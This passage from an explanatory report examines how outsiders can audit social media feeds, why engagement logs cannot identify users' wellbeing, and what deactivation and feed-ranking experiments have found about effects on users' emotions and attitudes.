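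Other audits are limited by their reliance on material from the company. Hired auditors depend on the documents and staff that the company provides, donated histories come from its export tool, and released code may differ from the code in use. A company can also change the part of a platform that it expects outsiders to inspect, as Meta did when it cleaned up the searches that Japanese regulators used.

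Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied a simplified version of this problem. In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang consider an auditor who asks a model for yes-or-no decisions on a chosen set of cases, S. From the answers, the auditor estimates some property μ, such as the difference between two groups' chances of getting a yes. Afterwards, the company may switch to any model in an agreed family, provided that it gives the same answers on S. The estimate is manipulation-proof to within ε if, for every such model h′,

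|μ(h′) − estimate| ≤ ε

Suppose the company approves everyone whose score is above a single cutoff between 0 and 1. An auditor can locate the cutoff to within about a thousandth by asking ten questions, each of which halves the remaining range. The company then can't change its decisions much without contradicting an earlier answer.

Flexible models leave far more room for manipulation than a single cutoff does. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024) that if a model can fit any data, no method of choosing the questions does better than picking them at random. The auditor can't infer anything about one user from an answer about another. If an auditor has asked about 1,000 people out of 20 million, the company could keep those 1,000 answers and change all the others. Large modern models are much closer to this case than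 to the single cutoff.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a partial defence against companies that give auditors wrong answers in order to look fair. An auditor who privately knows the correct answer in some cases can notice when a company gives too many wrong ones. A public set of test cases does not work, because the company can prepare for it. Even with private knowledge, an auditor can only limit how much unfairness the company hides.

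These results concern decisions that are right or wrong, but there is no correct feed to compare with. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is to collect donated histories in secret and compare them with the feeds of test accounts that behave the same way. If the test accounts' feeds were consistently cleaner, the auditor would have reason to be suspicious. To pass, the company would have to clean up real users' feeds too, which is what the auditor wants.

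### What researchers can obtain under Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. One of them, Article 40(12), lets qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, study data that are already publicly accessible, such as public posts and their view counts. These data help researchers measure what is popular, but they do not show what any particular person's feed contained.

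Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act covers data that are not public, and detailed rules for it took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need the data to study systemic risks in the European Union. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request.

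The rules give examples of what researchers may request, including individual users' histories of what they saw and engaged with, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of experiments on new features. A researcher could therefore ask for the results of a holdout like the one in Instagram's 2021 survey, if those results bear on risks in the European Union. Bekavac and Mayer note that the Act does not mention source code, but that nothing in Article 40(4) excludes it. Article 40(3) also allows regulators to require platforms to explain how their recommender systems work.

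A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend a request. It may argue that it does not have the data, or that access would endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. The lack of data matters for wellbeing research because Article 40 gives access to existing records but does not oblige a company to survey its users.

Researchers' legal right to data also needs enforcement. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned this access. The law's scope also remains open to argument. Mosnar and colleagues believe that Article 40(12) allowed them to use test accounts despite TikTok's terms of service. Their research served the purpose of the Act, but the article covers publicly accessible data, and a personalised feed may not count as public.

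### What people saw and what it did to them

Even a complete log may not show what people saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of logs from ordinary use of a mobile news app, covering 95,143 recommendations and 17,512 clicks. Where a recommendation list existed for the same day, only 11.29% of clicks were on articles in it, not far above the 9.13% expected from a random selection of that day's candidates. Readers reached many articles through headlines, category pages and other parts of the app. The logs did not record whether anyone had looked at the recommended list.

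Users can tell an auditor things that logs omit, but they don't reliably notice manipulation. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held workshops in which 21 people examined search results. Participants described effects on their trust and understanding that standard measures of relevance don't capture. But when a search engine seemed competent, they became less critical and could miss results that the researchers had manipulated.

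Knowing what a feed showed someone may reveal little about how it affected them, even when the content looks harmless. Kaplan and colleagues chose cooking as their innocuous topic but acknowledged that some people might want to avoid it for their mental health. Suppose TikTok shows the same pasta recipe to one student deciding what to make for dinner and another recovering from an eating disorder, and both watch to the end. An exposure audit would record the same video and the same 40 seconds of viewing for both.

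## Can wellbeing be inferred from behaviour and exposure data?

The two students who watched the same pasta recipe illustrate what statisticians call an identification problem. Data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of data would determine its value. If two different values would produce exactly the same data, collecting more won't show which one is correct.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that aims only to make its users happy. Its feed still fails to do so, because the platform assumes that people want whatever they spend time on.

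### Two feeds with identical logs

Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to leave. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v, the value of an average post to a user who still wants to be there
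- q, the span, or the chance after each post that the considered self wants another
- p, the moreishness, or the chance that a post keeps the user scrolling regardless
- W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing

A session has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there and gains v − W per post. In the second, the considered self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling, which costs W per post. Adding the two phases gives

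average posts viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

average utility = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the considered self doesn't open the app at all.

Take two invented feeds, both with v = 5 and W = 1:

| | Valuable feed | Moreish feed |
|---|---|---|
| Span (q) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Posts the user wanted | 5 | 1.25 |
| Posts the user did not want | 0.25 | 4 |
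| Average posts viewed | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Average utility | 19.75 | 1 |

Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, including the average. At any given length, whether one post, ten or fifty, the same share of sessions end in both feeds. The platform can tell that the two feeds contain different posts, but not which posts are moreish.

Experiments on session length don't reveal wellbeing either. If the platform makes the moreish feed slightly more moreish, sessions get longer and the experiment looks like a success. At p = 0.83, the average session reaches 6.25 posts and its utility falls to zero. Beyond that point the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, sessions are longest at the setting where the user's utility is zero. This may be why some people who delete their accounts were heavy users until the day they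 left.

If the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one for users, either it is more moreish than the best feed, or it has a longer span but less value per post, like a series of long instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

In the model, session length is also a good guide to users' utility when no post is very moreish and all posts are about equally valuable, because maximising it then lowers utility only slightly. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, v always stays within 0.1 of 5, and the best feed holds users for five posts with a utility of 20. Users' utility from the most engaging feed would then be at most 1.3 lower. Moreishness is not always bad. Funny videos may be both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable, in which case the best feed for users includes some moreish posts.

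The example proves that session lengths alone can't identify utility, but real platforms also record replies, searches, late-night use and much else. The model also assumes, generously, that users correctly foresee how a session will go before they open the app. "Utility" here means what a user wants from a session on reflection, which is closer to an absence of regret than to wellbeing over months.

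### Data that would separate them

A short survey at the end of each session would distinguish the two feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues work out how average utility changes with session length. In the example, a one-post session has a utility of 4 on either feed. A ten-post session has a utility of about 38 on the valuable feed but about −3 on the moreish one, because most of the ten posts on the moreish feed came after the user had had enough. The platform therefore needs only to ask whether people are more or less satisfied after long sessions than after short ones, which doesn't require a precise measure of happiness.

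It could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. Users of the moreish feed would regret four posts out of 5.25. Regretted time is useful for diagnosis but is a poor target, because a platform that drove everyone away would have none.

Some purely behavioural data would also help, if the platform included people who don't use the feed. Suppose people's alternatives vary, with W spread evenly between 0 and 5. About 95% of people would then use the valuable feed and only 24% the moreish one, even though sessions on the two feeds would be equally long.

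The platform could also interrupt sessions at random to suggest a break. In the example, the user would be ready to leave at 76% of interruptions on the moreish feed and 5% on the valuable one. Autoplay does the opposite by encouraging people to keep watching. If it raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. But these tests rely on the designer's assumptions about how breaks and autoplay affect people, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that those can't come from the data alone. For example, a user might leave after an interruption because it was irritating.

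Users may also change their behaviour to influence what the algorithm recommends. In the model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), people who want a better feed sometimes have to resist posts that tempt them so that the system stops recommending similar ones. In engagement logs, this restraint would look like a lack of interest.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

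A different approach is to pick one behaviour whose meaning seems clear and use it to interpret all the others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this with three days of data on notifications that Twitter's algorithm sent to its users about tweets. They treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. The platform then ranks by

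P(V = 1 | everything the user did)

which is the probability that the user valued the notification, given their behaviour.

The trusted signal is called an anchor. On Twitter it was the "See less often" button. The researchers assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value, so the notifications that users clicked it on are a sample of those they don't value. Suppose, to simplify, that users reply to 3% of all notifications but to only 1% of those they want to see less often. If users value half of all notifications, they must reply to 5% of the ones they value, and five out of six replies are to notifications they value.

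The full method needs three assumptions about the anchor. Value must affect the chance that a user clicks the anchor, whatever else the user has done. Clicking the anchor must not influence the other recorded behaviours. Once a user has clicked the anchor, knowing whether they opened the notification first must add no information about whether they valued it.

The researchers also had to specify which behaviours depend on which others. Their first attempt left out that people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. As a result, opening a notification lowered the estimated probability of value from 0.5 to 0.44, and watching its video lowered it to 0.25. After the researchers added the missing dependencies, these probabilities became 0.69 and 0.77, and a reply gave a probability of 0.93.

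The researchers noticed the mistake because the results contradicted their expectations. That is a sensible way to debug a model, but it makes the corrected figures weak evidence that engagement reflects value, since the researchers already expected it to. They recommend comparing the measure with survey answers, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

Other inputs were educated guesses. To estimate how often people open notifications they value, Milli and colleagues compared notifications chosen by the algorithm with others sent at random. They assumed that users valued half of the first group and none of the second. They acknowledge that if the algorithm had learned to write tempting notifications, the method would count the extra clicks as value.

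The method's estimates can be wrong if the anchor is wrong. In the simplified example, suppose that 30% of "See less often" clicks come from people who liked the tweet but wanted fewer interruptions. The reply rate among those notifications would be 2.2% instead of 1%, and the method would estimate that only 63% of replies are signs of value, when the true figure is 83%. No one could detect the error from the data. A positive anchor such as Twitter's "Favorite" button can fail in the same way, because people also used the button to bookmark tweets and to end conversations politely.

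Even an anchor that is right every time someone uses it can mislead if the posts it identifies differ from the other posts people don't value. For example, someone who compulsively watches arguments may never ask to see fewer of them. The sample of unvalued posts would then contain hardly any of these arguments, and the model could treat hours of compulsive viewing as a sign of value.

### What surveys add

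Asking people directly avoids some of this guesswork. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they curated for themselves were less similar to the engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) combines what users choose with how they rate it afterwards. In its model, each item has a level of enrichment, which is what the user really gets from it, and a level of temptation. Both affect choices and ratings, but enrichment counts for more in ratings. For example, if enrichment has a weight of 30% in choices and 80% in ratings, and temptation has the remaining weight, a documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 scores 3.8 as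 a choice and 6.8 as a rating. A gossip video with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8 scores 6.2 and 3.2. A platform that knew the weights could calculate an item's enrichment and temptation from its two scores.

The method depends on the plausible assumption that people are more thoughtful when they rate. If they were more impulsive when rating, the same data would fit equally well with the labels "enrichment" and "temptation" swapped.

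Platforms can't survey everyone about everything, so several train models to predict survey answers from the content, the user and past engagement. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation. Some of the rest must be noise, because people answer carelessly, and even a weak predictor can be useful when a system ranks thousands of posts. Still, the low correlation is direct evidence that a platform can infer little about a user's opinion of a single post.

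Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. People rarely give less than four out of five, so YouTube once offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change to the ranking. A company could do the same to make a bad feed look good.

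### What missing answers cost

Most people ignore surveys. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% for a survey inside an app. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) explains how nonresponse affects the results of election polls, and the same arithmetic applies to surveys inside apps.

Suppose that 5% of users reply and rate their feed 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The population average is

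0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × (average among people who did not reply)

The second average could be anything from 0 to 1, so the population average could be anything from 0.03 to 0.98. Surveying ten times as many people would not narrow this range if 95% of them still didn't reply. Only assumptions about the silent majority can do that:

| Assumption about people who did not reply | Possible population average |
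|---|---|
| None | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| They are no happier than those who replied | 0.03 to 0.60 |
| Their average is between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.315 to 0.695 |
| Their average is within 0.1 of the repliers' | 0.505 to 0.695 |
| Their average is the same as the repliers' | 0.60 |

Companies usually report something close to the last row. There is some evidence for the second row, at least in customer service. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found that customers who left no rating after an online chat had probably had worse experiences than those who left one. Social media users might differ, since angry people may be especially keen to answer.

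The usual remedy for survey non-response is weighting. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper by TikTok staff, describes a model that predicts how likely each user is to answer a survey and gives more weight to those who seldom do, much as Pinterest corrects for its uneven sampling of posts. This corrects for having too few reluctant users in the sample, but it doesn't help if the reluctant users who answered are happier than those who didn't. Dominitz and Manski show that without some assumption about the people who didn't respond, weighting doesn't narrow the range of possible results at all.

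Comparing two feeds in an experiment is easier, but it still requires an assumption. Suppose 5% of each group answer the survey, with averages of 0.6 and 0.7. Without assumptions, we can't even tell which feed people prefer. But if the gap between people who answer and people who don't is the same in both groups, the second feed is better by exactly 0.1, whatever the size of that gap. This assumption is reasonable for a small change to the ranking, but less so if one feed is bad enough that its unhappiest users stop opening the app and never see the survey.

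A platform could replace much of this guesswork with data by paying a few hundred randomly chosen non-repliers enough that nearly all answer. If they averaged 0.4, the estimate for everyone would be 0.41.

### When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term one

Wellbeing changes slowly, while most experiments last days or weeks. Platforms have the same problem with their own long-term goals, such as keeping users, and one common solution is a surrogate index. Analysts use past data to build a formula that predicts a long-term outcome from several short-term measures, then apply it to the short-term results of a new experiment.

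*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for inferring a long-term outcome from short-term measures. First, the comparison in the new experiment must be fair, which random assignment ensures. Second, the change being tested must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, so that once we know those, knowing which group a user was in doesn't help predict the outcome (surrogacy). Third, the relationship between the short-term measures and the outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the past data (comparability).

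If surrogacy fails, the index can predict a gain when the real effect is a loss, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose that each extra minute of daily use has been associated with a rise of half a percentage point in the share of users who are still active six months later. A new ranking adds two minutes, so the index predicts a gain of one point. But the ranking gets those minutes from clickbait, which makes people trust the app less. That loss of trust lowers the share by three points, so the net effect is a loss of two.

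Past data can also mislead analysts about cause and effect. People with a lot of free time use an app more and are more likely to keep using it, even if the extra use isn't why they stay. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on such data were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

This example comes from Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a summary of a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts thought reversals were rare. At Netflix, a decision based on two weeks of data would have matched one based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

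However, one of the exceptions they identified was changes to content quality, which matter most here. Facebook's clickbait experiment and YouTube's tabloid-video experiment are two examples. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first worked harder to refine their searches, which could look like engagement, and then gradually came back less often. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than the comparison group's after a year.

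The reassuring figures may also be too optimistic. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies usually stop experiments early if the results look very good or very bad, so the experiments that run for a long time aren't typical. A team that knows the formula can also game it. If use on day 7 has predicted use on day 60, the team can send everyone a notification on day 7, which raises use that day without doing much for use on day 60.

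Building a surrogate index requires past data on the outcome it predicts. Platforms have years of records of who kept using their apps, but to build an index of wellbeing they would first have to survey the same people repeatedly over months. Even then, surrogacy is unlikely to hold exactly, because a permanent change to the ranking continues to affect people after the short-term measurements end.

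### The case for behavioural data

The first advantage of behavioural data over surveys is quantity. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two feeds, a researcher needs about 6,300 survey answers from each group. At a 5% response rate, the researcher must invite about 125,000 people per group. A platform can record the behaviour of all of them at almost no cost, which lets it test small changes and study small groups of users that a survey would miss.

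Behaviour is also hard to fake at scale. A campaign group could distort a survey with a few thousand insincere answers, but it would struggle to make millions of people open an app every day for a year. Engagement with individual posts is much easier to fake. Cunningham and colleagues note that people can game engagement, most of which comes from a small fraction of users.

Some theorists think the main problem is how platforms use the data. Besbes and Kanoria (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, show that ranking by engagement can leave users much worse off. But they also describe a patient platform that mixes popular items with riskier ones that some users might love, and learns from what each person picks. In their model, this platform achieves nearly the best possible results for both users and engagement. This is encouraging, but it assumes that choices reveal what people want,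 which Kleinberg and colleagues dispute.

The best behavioural evidence is probably long-run retention, or whether people are still using a platform months later. People may scroll without thinking, but they have a chance to reflect before coming back the next day. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, nobody keeps returning to a feed that leaves them worse off. Platform data offer some support for this. Yu and colleagues report that the share of TikTok users who say they liked a video is strongly correlated with the number of people who use the app each day. Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models of survey answers was correlated with retention, though not every survey was.

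But retention shows only that people prefer the app to their alternatives, not by how much. The users in the first example would keep returning to either feed, although one was worth almost 20 times as much to them. Habit and notifications may also bring people back before they have considered whether they want to return.

A popular app can also make the alternatives worse. If the classmates of the girl photographed on the school bus arrange everything in a group chat on the app, she would lose most of her social life by leaving. She would then open it every day and count towards its retention, even if she would be happier in a class where nobody else used it.

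## What do experiments that ask users about their wellbeing find?

Researchers can't tell from engagement logs whether a feed is good for people, so they have changed people's feeds, or paid people to leave an app, and then asked them how they felt. Most of the effects they found are small. Several of the best-known experiments mainly measured political attitudes, so participants may have felt better or worse even when an experiment found no effect.

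### Twitter's ranking, one tweet at a time

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users about individual tweets. In February 2023, participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

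The table shows how answers about the engagement-ranked tweets differed from answers about the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Readers' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Felt angry | +0.27 |
| Felt anxious | +0.12 |
| Felt happy | +0.12 |
| Felt sad | +0.09 |
| Wanted more tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Felt angry (political tweets only) | +0.37 |
| Wanted more tweets like it (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
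| Felt warmly about political opponents (political tweets only) | −0.17 |

Readers felt more of all four emotions when they saw tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking, and anger increased the most. The researchers had predicted that the ranking would make people happier and less angry, because platforms test rankings partly on whether users come back. Readers also liked the ranking's choice of political tweets less than the chronological selection, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking kept people on the site for longer.

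Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed produced less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It also contained fewer hostile political tweets, but almost all of the reduction was in tweets attacking the reader's own side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell much further, and the feed did not fill with tweets from the reader's own side.

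The gain in happiness came partly from the study's design. The same people said how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it in one sitting, and people tend to want more of what has just cheered them up. The simulation also drew from only twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement.

The study measured how participants felt about single tweets, which they had to read instead of scrolling past, and did not measure their wellbeing. Someone could be briefly angry at six tweets and still have a good week. The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ for political content.

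### Paying people to leave

In the best-known early deactivation trial, published in 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Among 1,637 participants, those who deactivated their accounts reported subjective wellbeing 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who stayed.

Two of the same researchers later helped lead a pair of trials about twenty times as large, described in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). Working with Meta before the 2020 presidential election, the team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the app for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first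 week. The results therefore measure the effect of five extra weeks away.

After the election, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the three answers into an index of emotional state. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes they had planned to test.

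An effect of 0.060 would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to just above the 52nd. Averaged over both apps and all three questions, the change was equivalent to about 4 in 100 people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". It was about a fifth of the effect of a typical psychological intervention, such as a course of mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy. Few people would notice a change that small, though it could matter across a hundred million users.

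Phone tracking of about a quarter of the participants showed how they spent the time they saved. People who left Instagram spent as long on their phones as before, because they used other apps instead. Their result therefore compares Instagram with a mixture of alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and it can't show whether they would have felt better with less social media overall. People who left Facebook freed 37 minutes a day and spent about nine of them on something other than apps.

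Among the age and sex groups on Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 showed the largest effect, at 0.111 standard deviations. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. On Facebook, the benefit was larger for people over 35. Neither trial included anyone under 18, the group at the centre of the New Mexico case.

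The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objected to viral posts that called the results shocking, arguing that the study had found little evidence of harm. "Little" fairly describes the size of the harm but understates the evidence, since the Facebook trial was large enough to establish a small harm with some confidence. Reason also noted that eight of the 27 co-authors worked for Meta. Under the project's terms, however, the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

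Hundreds of papers have studied users' wellbeing without experiments, by comparing heavy users with light users or by following the same people as their use rose and fell. When Allcott and colleagues applied those methods to their own experimental data, the estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Meta's own deactivation study

Meta also ran a deactivation study without outside academics. It became public in November 2025 through filings in a lawsuit that US school districts had brought against Meta and other social media companies. According to The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on the study, a 2020 project called Mercury. Internal documents recorded that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely,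 and compared themselves with others less.

According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the filings allege that Meta then called off further work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. At least one employee disagreed, insisting in a message quoted by Firstpost that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Meta said publicly that it had stopped the study because of methodological flaws and that it had long worked to protect teenagers, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*.

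The complaint about media coverage has some merit. Participants know when they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better after a week away and answer accordingly. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having both groups deactivate for at least a week, so that everyone knew they were in a study about leaving. Meta could have done something similar. This flaw is a reason to run a better experiment, and it would matter just as much if people had reported feeling worse.

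The plaintiffs chose which documents to quote, and the sentence about the findings gives their direction but not their size, so readers can't tell whether Mercury found a bigger effect than the election trials. Mercury's result points in the same direction as the trials' results, which makes it harder to believe that it was only an artefact of bad publicity.

### Experiments that measured attitudes

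Deactivating an account removes the good and bad parts of a feed together. To find out which parts matter, researchers have to leave people on the app and change what they see. Most of the large experiments that did this were about politics.

In an experiment that Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, a browser extension changed people's X feeds for ten days so that posts likely to increase hostility between the parties appeared lower down. Stray and colleagues report that this narrowed the gap between participants' feelings about the two parties by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, compared with 1.5 in their own six-month experiment. Attitudes towards the other party can improve without any improvement in wellbeing.

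The largest body of this work comes from the same partnership with Meta as the deactivation trials. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks. They detected no effects on either platform, with samples of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram.

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues examined data on every active adult user in the United States for *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (*Science Advances*, July 2026). The average user saw relatively little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and a small share of users saw much of it. The researchers then ran an experiment lasting several months that cut consenting users' exposure to these sources by about 70%. This did not measurably change users' beliefs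 or attitudes.

A misinformation researcher, writing in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), called the study the most rigorous yet but warned that technology companies might use it to exonerate themselves. Concentrated exposure is a good reason for caution. If 5% of participants see nearly all the misinformation, and removing it changes their beliefs by 0.2 standard deviations (a substantial effect) but changes nobody else's, the average moves by only 0.01 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect that reliably.

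The null result is informative about the typical user. If people see very little misinformation, removing most of it can't have much effect. The control group may also have seen less misinformation than usual, because Meta's emergency measures were in force for part of the 2020 election period.

Other changes to political content do seem to affect beliefs. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used a custom mobile app to hide political leaders' posts from people's X feeds. They report in *The Elite Effect* that this made participants less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share content from unreliable sources. Like the Meta experiments on misinformation, this one tested what people believed, and people who hold no false beliefs may still be unhappy, for example if they spend every evening arguing with strangers.

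### New rankings and wellbeing

In their trial on Facebook, Reddit and X, Stray and colleagues asked participants a standard set of five wellbeing questions from the World Health Organization about the previous two weeks, such as how often they had felt calm and relaxed or woken up feeling fresh. Across the five alternative rankings, average wellbeing changed by −0.003 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

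The researchers also asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. These experiences became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Two rankings accounted for most of the decline. One added news from credible sources, and the other replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about each party. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and the news may have been depressing.

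The ranking that added news was also one of the two that significantly reduced polarization. A platform could therefore make its users less hostile to one another while making its feed slightly less pleasant, and it would miss the second effect if it tracked only polarization.

The wellbeing result is weaker evidence than the sample of 9,386 people might suggest, because the extension affected so little of anyone's day. It worked only on computers, and recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes of active use a day across all three platforms. In the deactivation trial, people gave up 37 minutes of Facebook a day and their wellbeing improved by 0.060 standard deviations. If the effect were proportional to time, removing all 8.5 minutes would improve wellbeing by about 0.014 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues could not have detected an effect that small, and they only rearranged the posts.

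### Hiding toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports the most surprising result, that hiding toxic posts and comments for six weeks made users more anxious and depressed. The experiment used an extension like the one that had reduced people's time on Facebook in 2022.

One experiment enrolled 1,394 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and analysed the 664 who completed the second survey and had used the study's browser extension. For 60% of those enrolled, the extension hid anything a classifier scored above 0.33 for toxicity. Half of the control group kept their normal feeds. For the other half, the extension hid a similar amount of content at random, to test whether gaps in the feed alone upset people.

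Participants answered two questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression. In the group whose feeds had toxic posts hidden, symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still elevated in a follow-up survey at twelve weeks. Hiding posts at random had no such effect.

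The researchers attribute the result to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Toxic posts often come from people the user knows, or concern things their friends are arguing about, so hiding them also hides part of the user's social life. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mostly used Reddit, where users follow topics more than friends. People also became less inclined to rate themselves as morally better than others, perhaps because they saw fewer badly behaved strangers to compare themselves with.

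If this is right, an audit can't assume that a falling toxicity score is good news for users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms label toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them, or moderate acquaintances' posts more lightly than influencers' posts. They don't conclude that moderation is futile, since hate speech can also lead to violence offline. The trial also didn't measure the effects on people attacked in toxic posts, who might benefit a great deal if fewer users saw those posts.

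There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. It is two and a half times as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook, although the extension removed only part of the feed. Leaving may also lower wellbeing in other ways that offset some of the benefit, but the comparison is still odd. One of Stray and colleagues' rankings demoted toxic posts on the same three platforms and changed wellbeing by just 0.003 standard deviations. Demoting a post is milder than hiding it, and the two studies used different questionnaires. Even so, if both measured roughly the same thing, their results are only just compatible.

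### What each trial could have missed

The table sets the smallest effect each trial could reliably detect at about 2.8 times the trial's standard error, because a true effect of that size has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Positive numbers mean people felt better. Some standard errors are calculated from published p-values or confidence intervals, so the last two columns are approximate.

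| Change | Estimated effect | 95% range | Reliably detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook | +0.060 | +0.03 to +0.09 | 0.04 |
| Leaving Instagram | +0.041 | +0.01 to +0.07 | 0.05 |
| Leaving Instagram, women aged 18–24 | +0.111 | +0.04 to +0.18 | 0.10 |
| Five alternative rankings | −0.003 | −0.04 to +0.03 | 0.05 |
| Hiding toxic posts | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 | 0.14 |

The trial that hid toxic posts was the least precise. If the true harm were 0.06 standard deviations, the trial would have had only about a one in five chance of finding a significant effect. Only estimates of at least 0.10 would have been significant, so any significant result would have overstated the harm. Small studies that report significant effects often exaggerate them for this reason.

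The same problem probably affects the older deactivation trials. Allcott and colleagues found seven that lasted at least a week, with samples of 130 to 1,955 people and effects of 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations. On average, these trials could reliably detect only effects above about 0.2. Their combined estimate is a benefit of 0.11, almost twice what the large Facebook trial found. Small trials with disappointing results may have been less likely to be published, which would help explain the difference.

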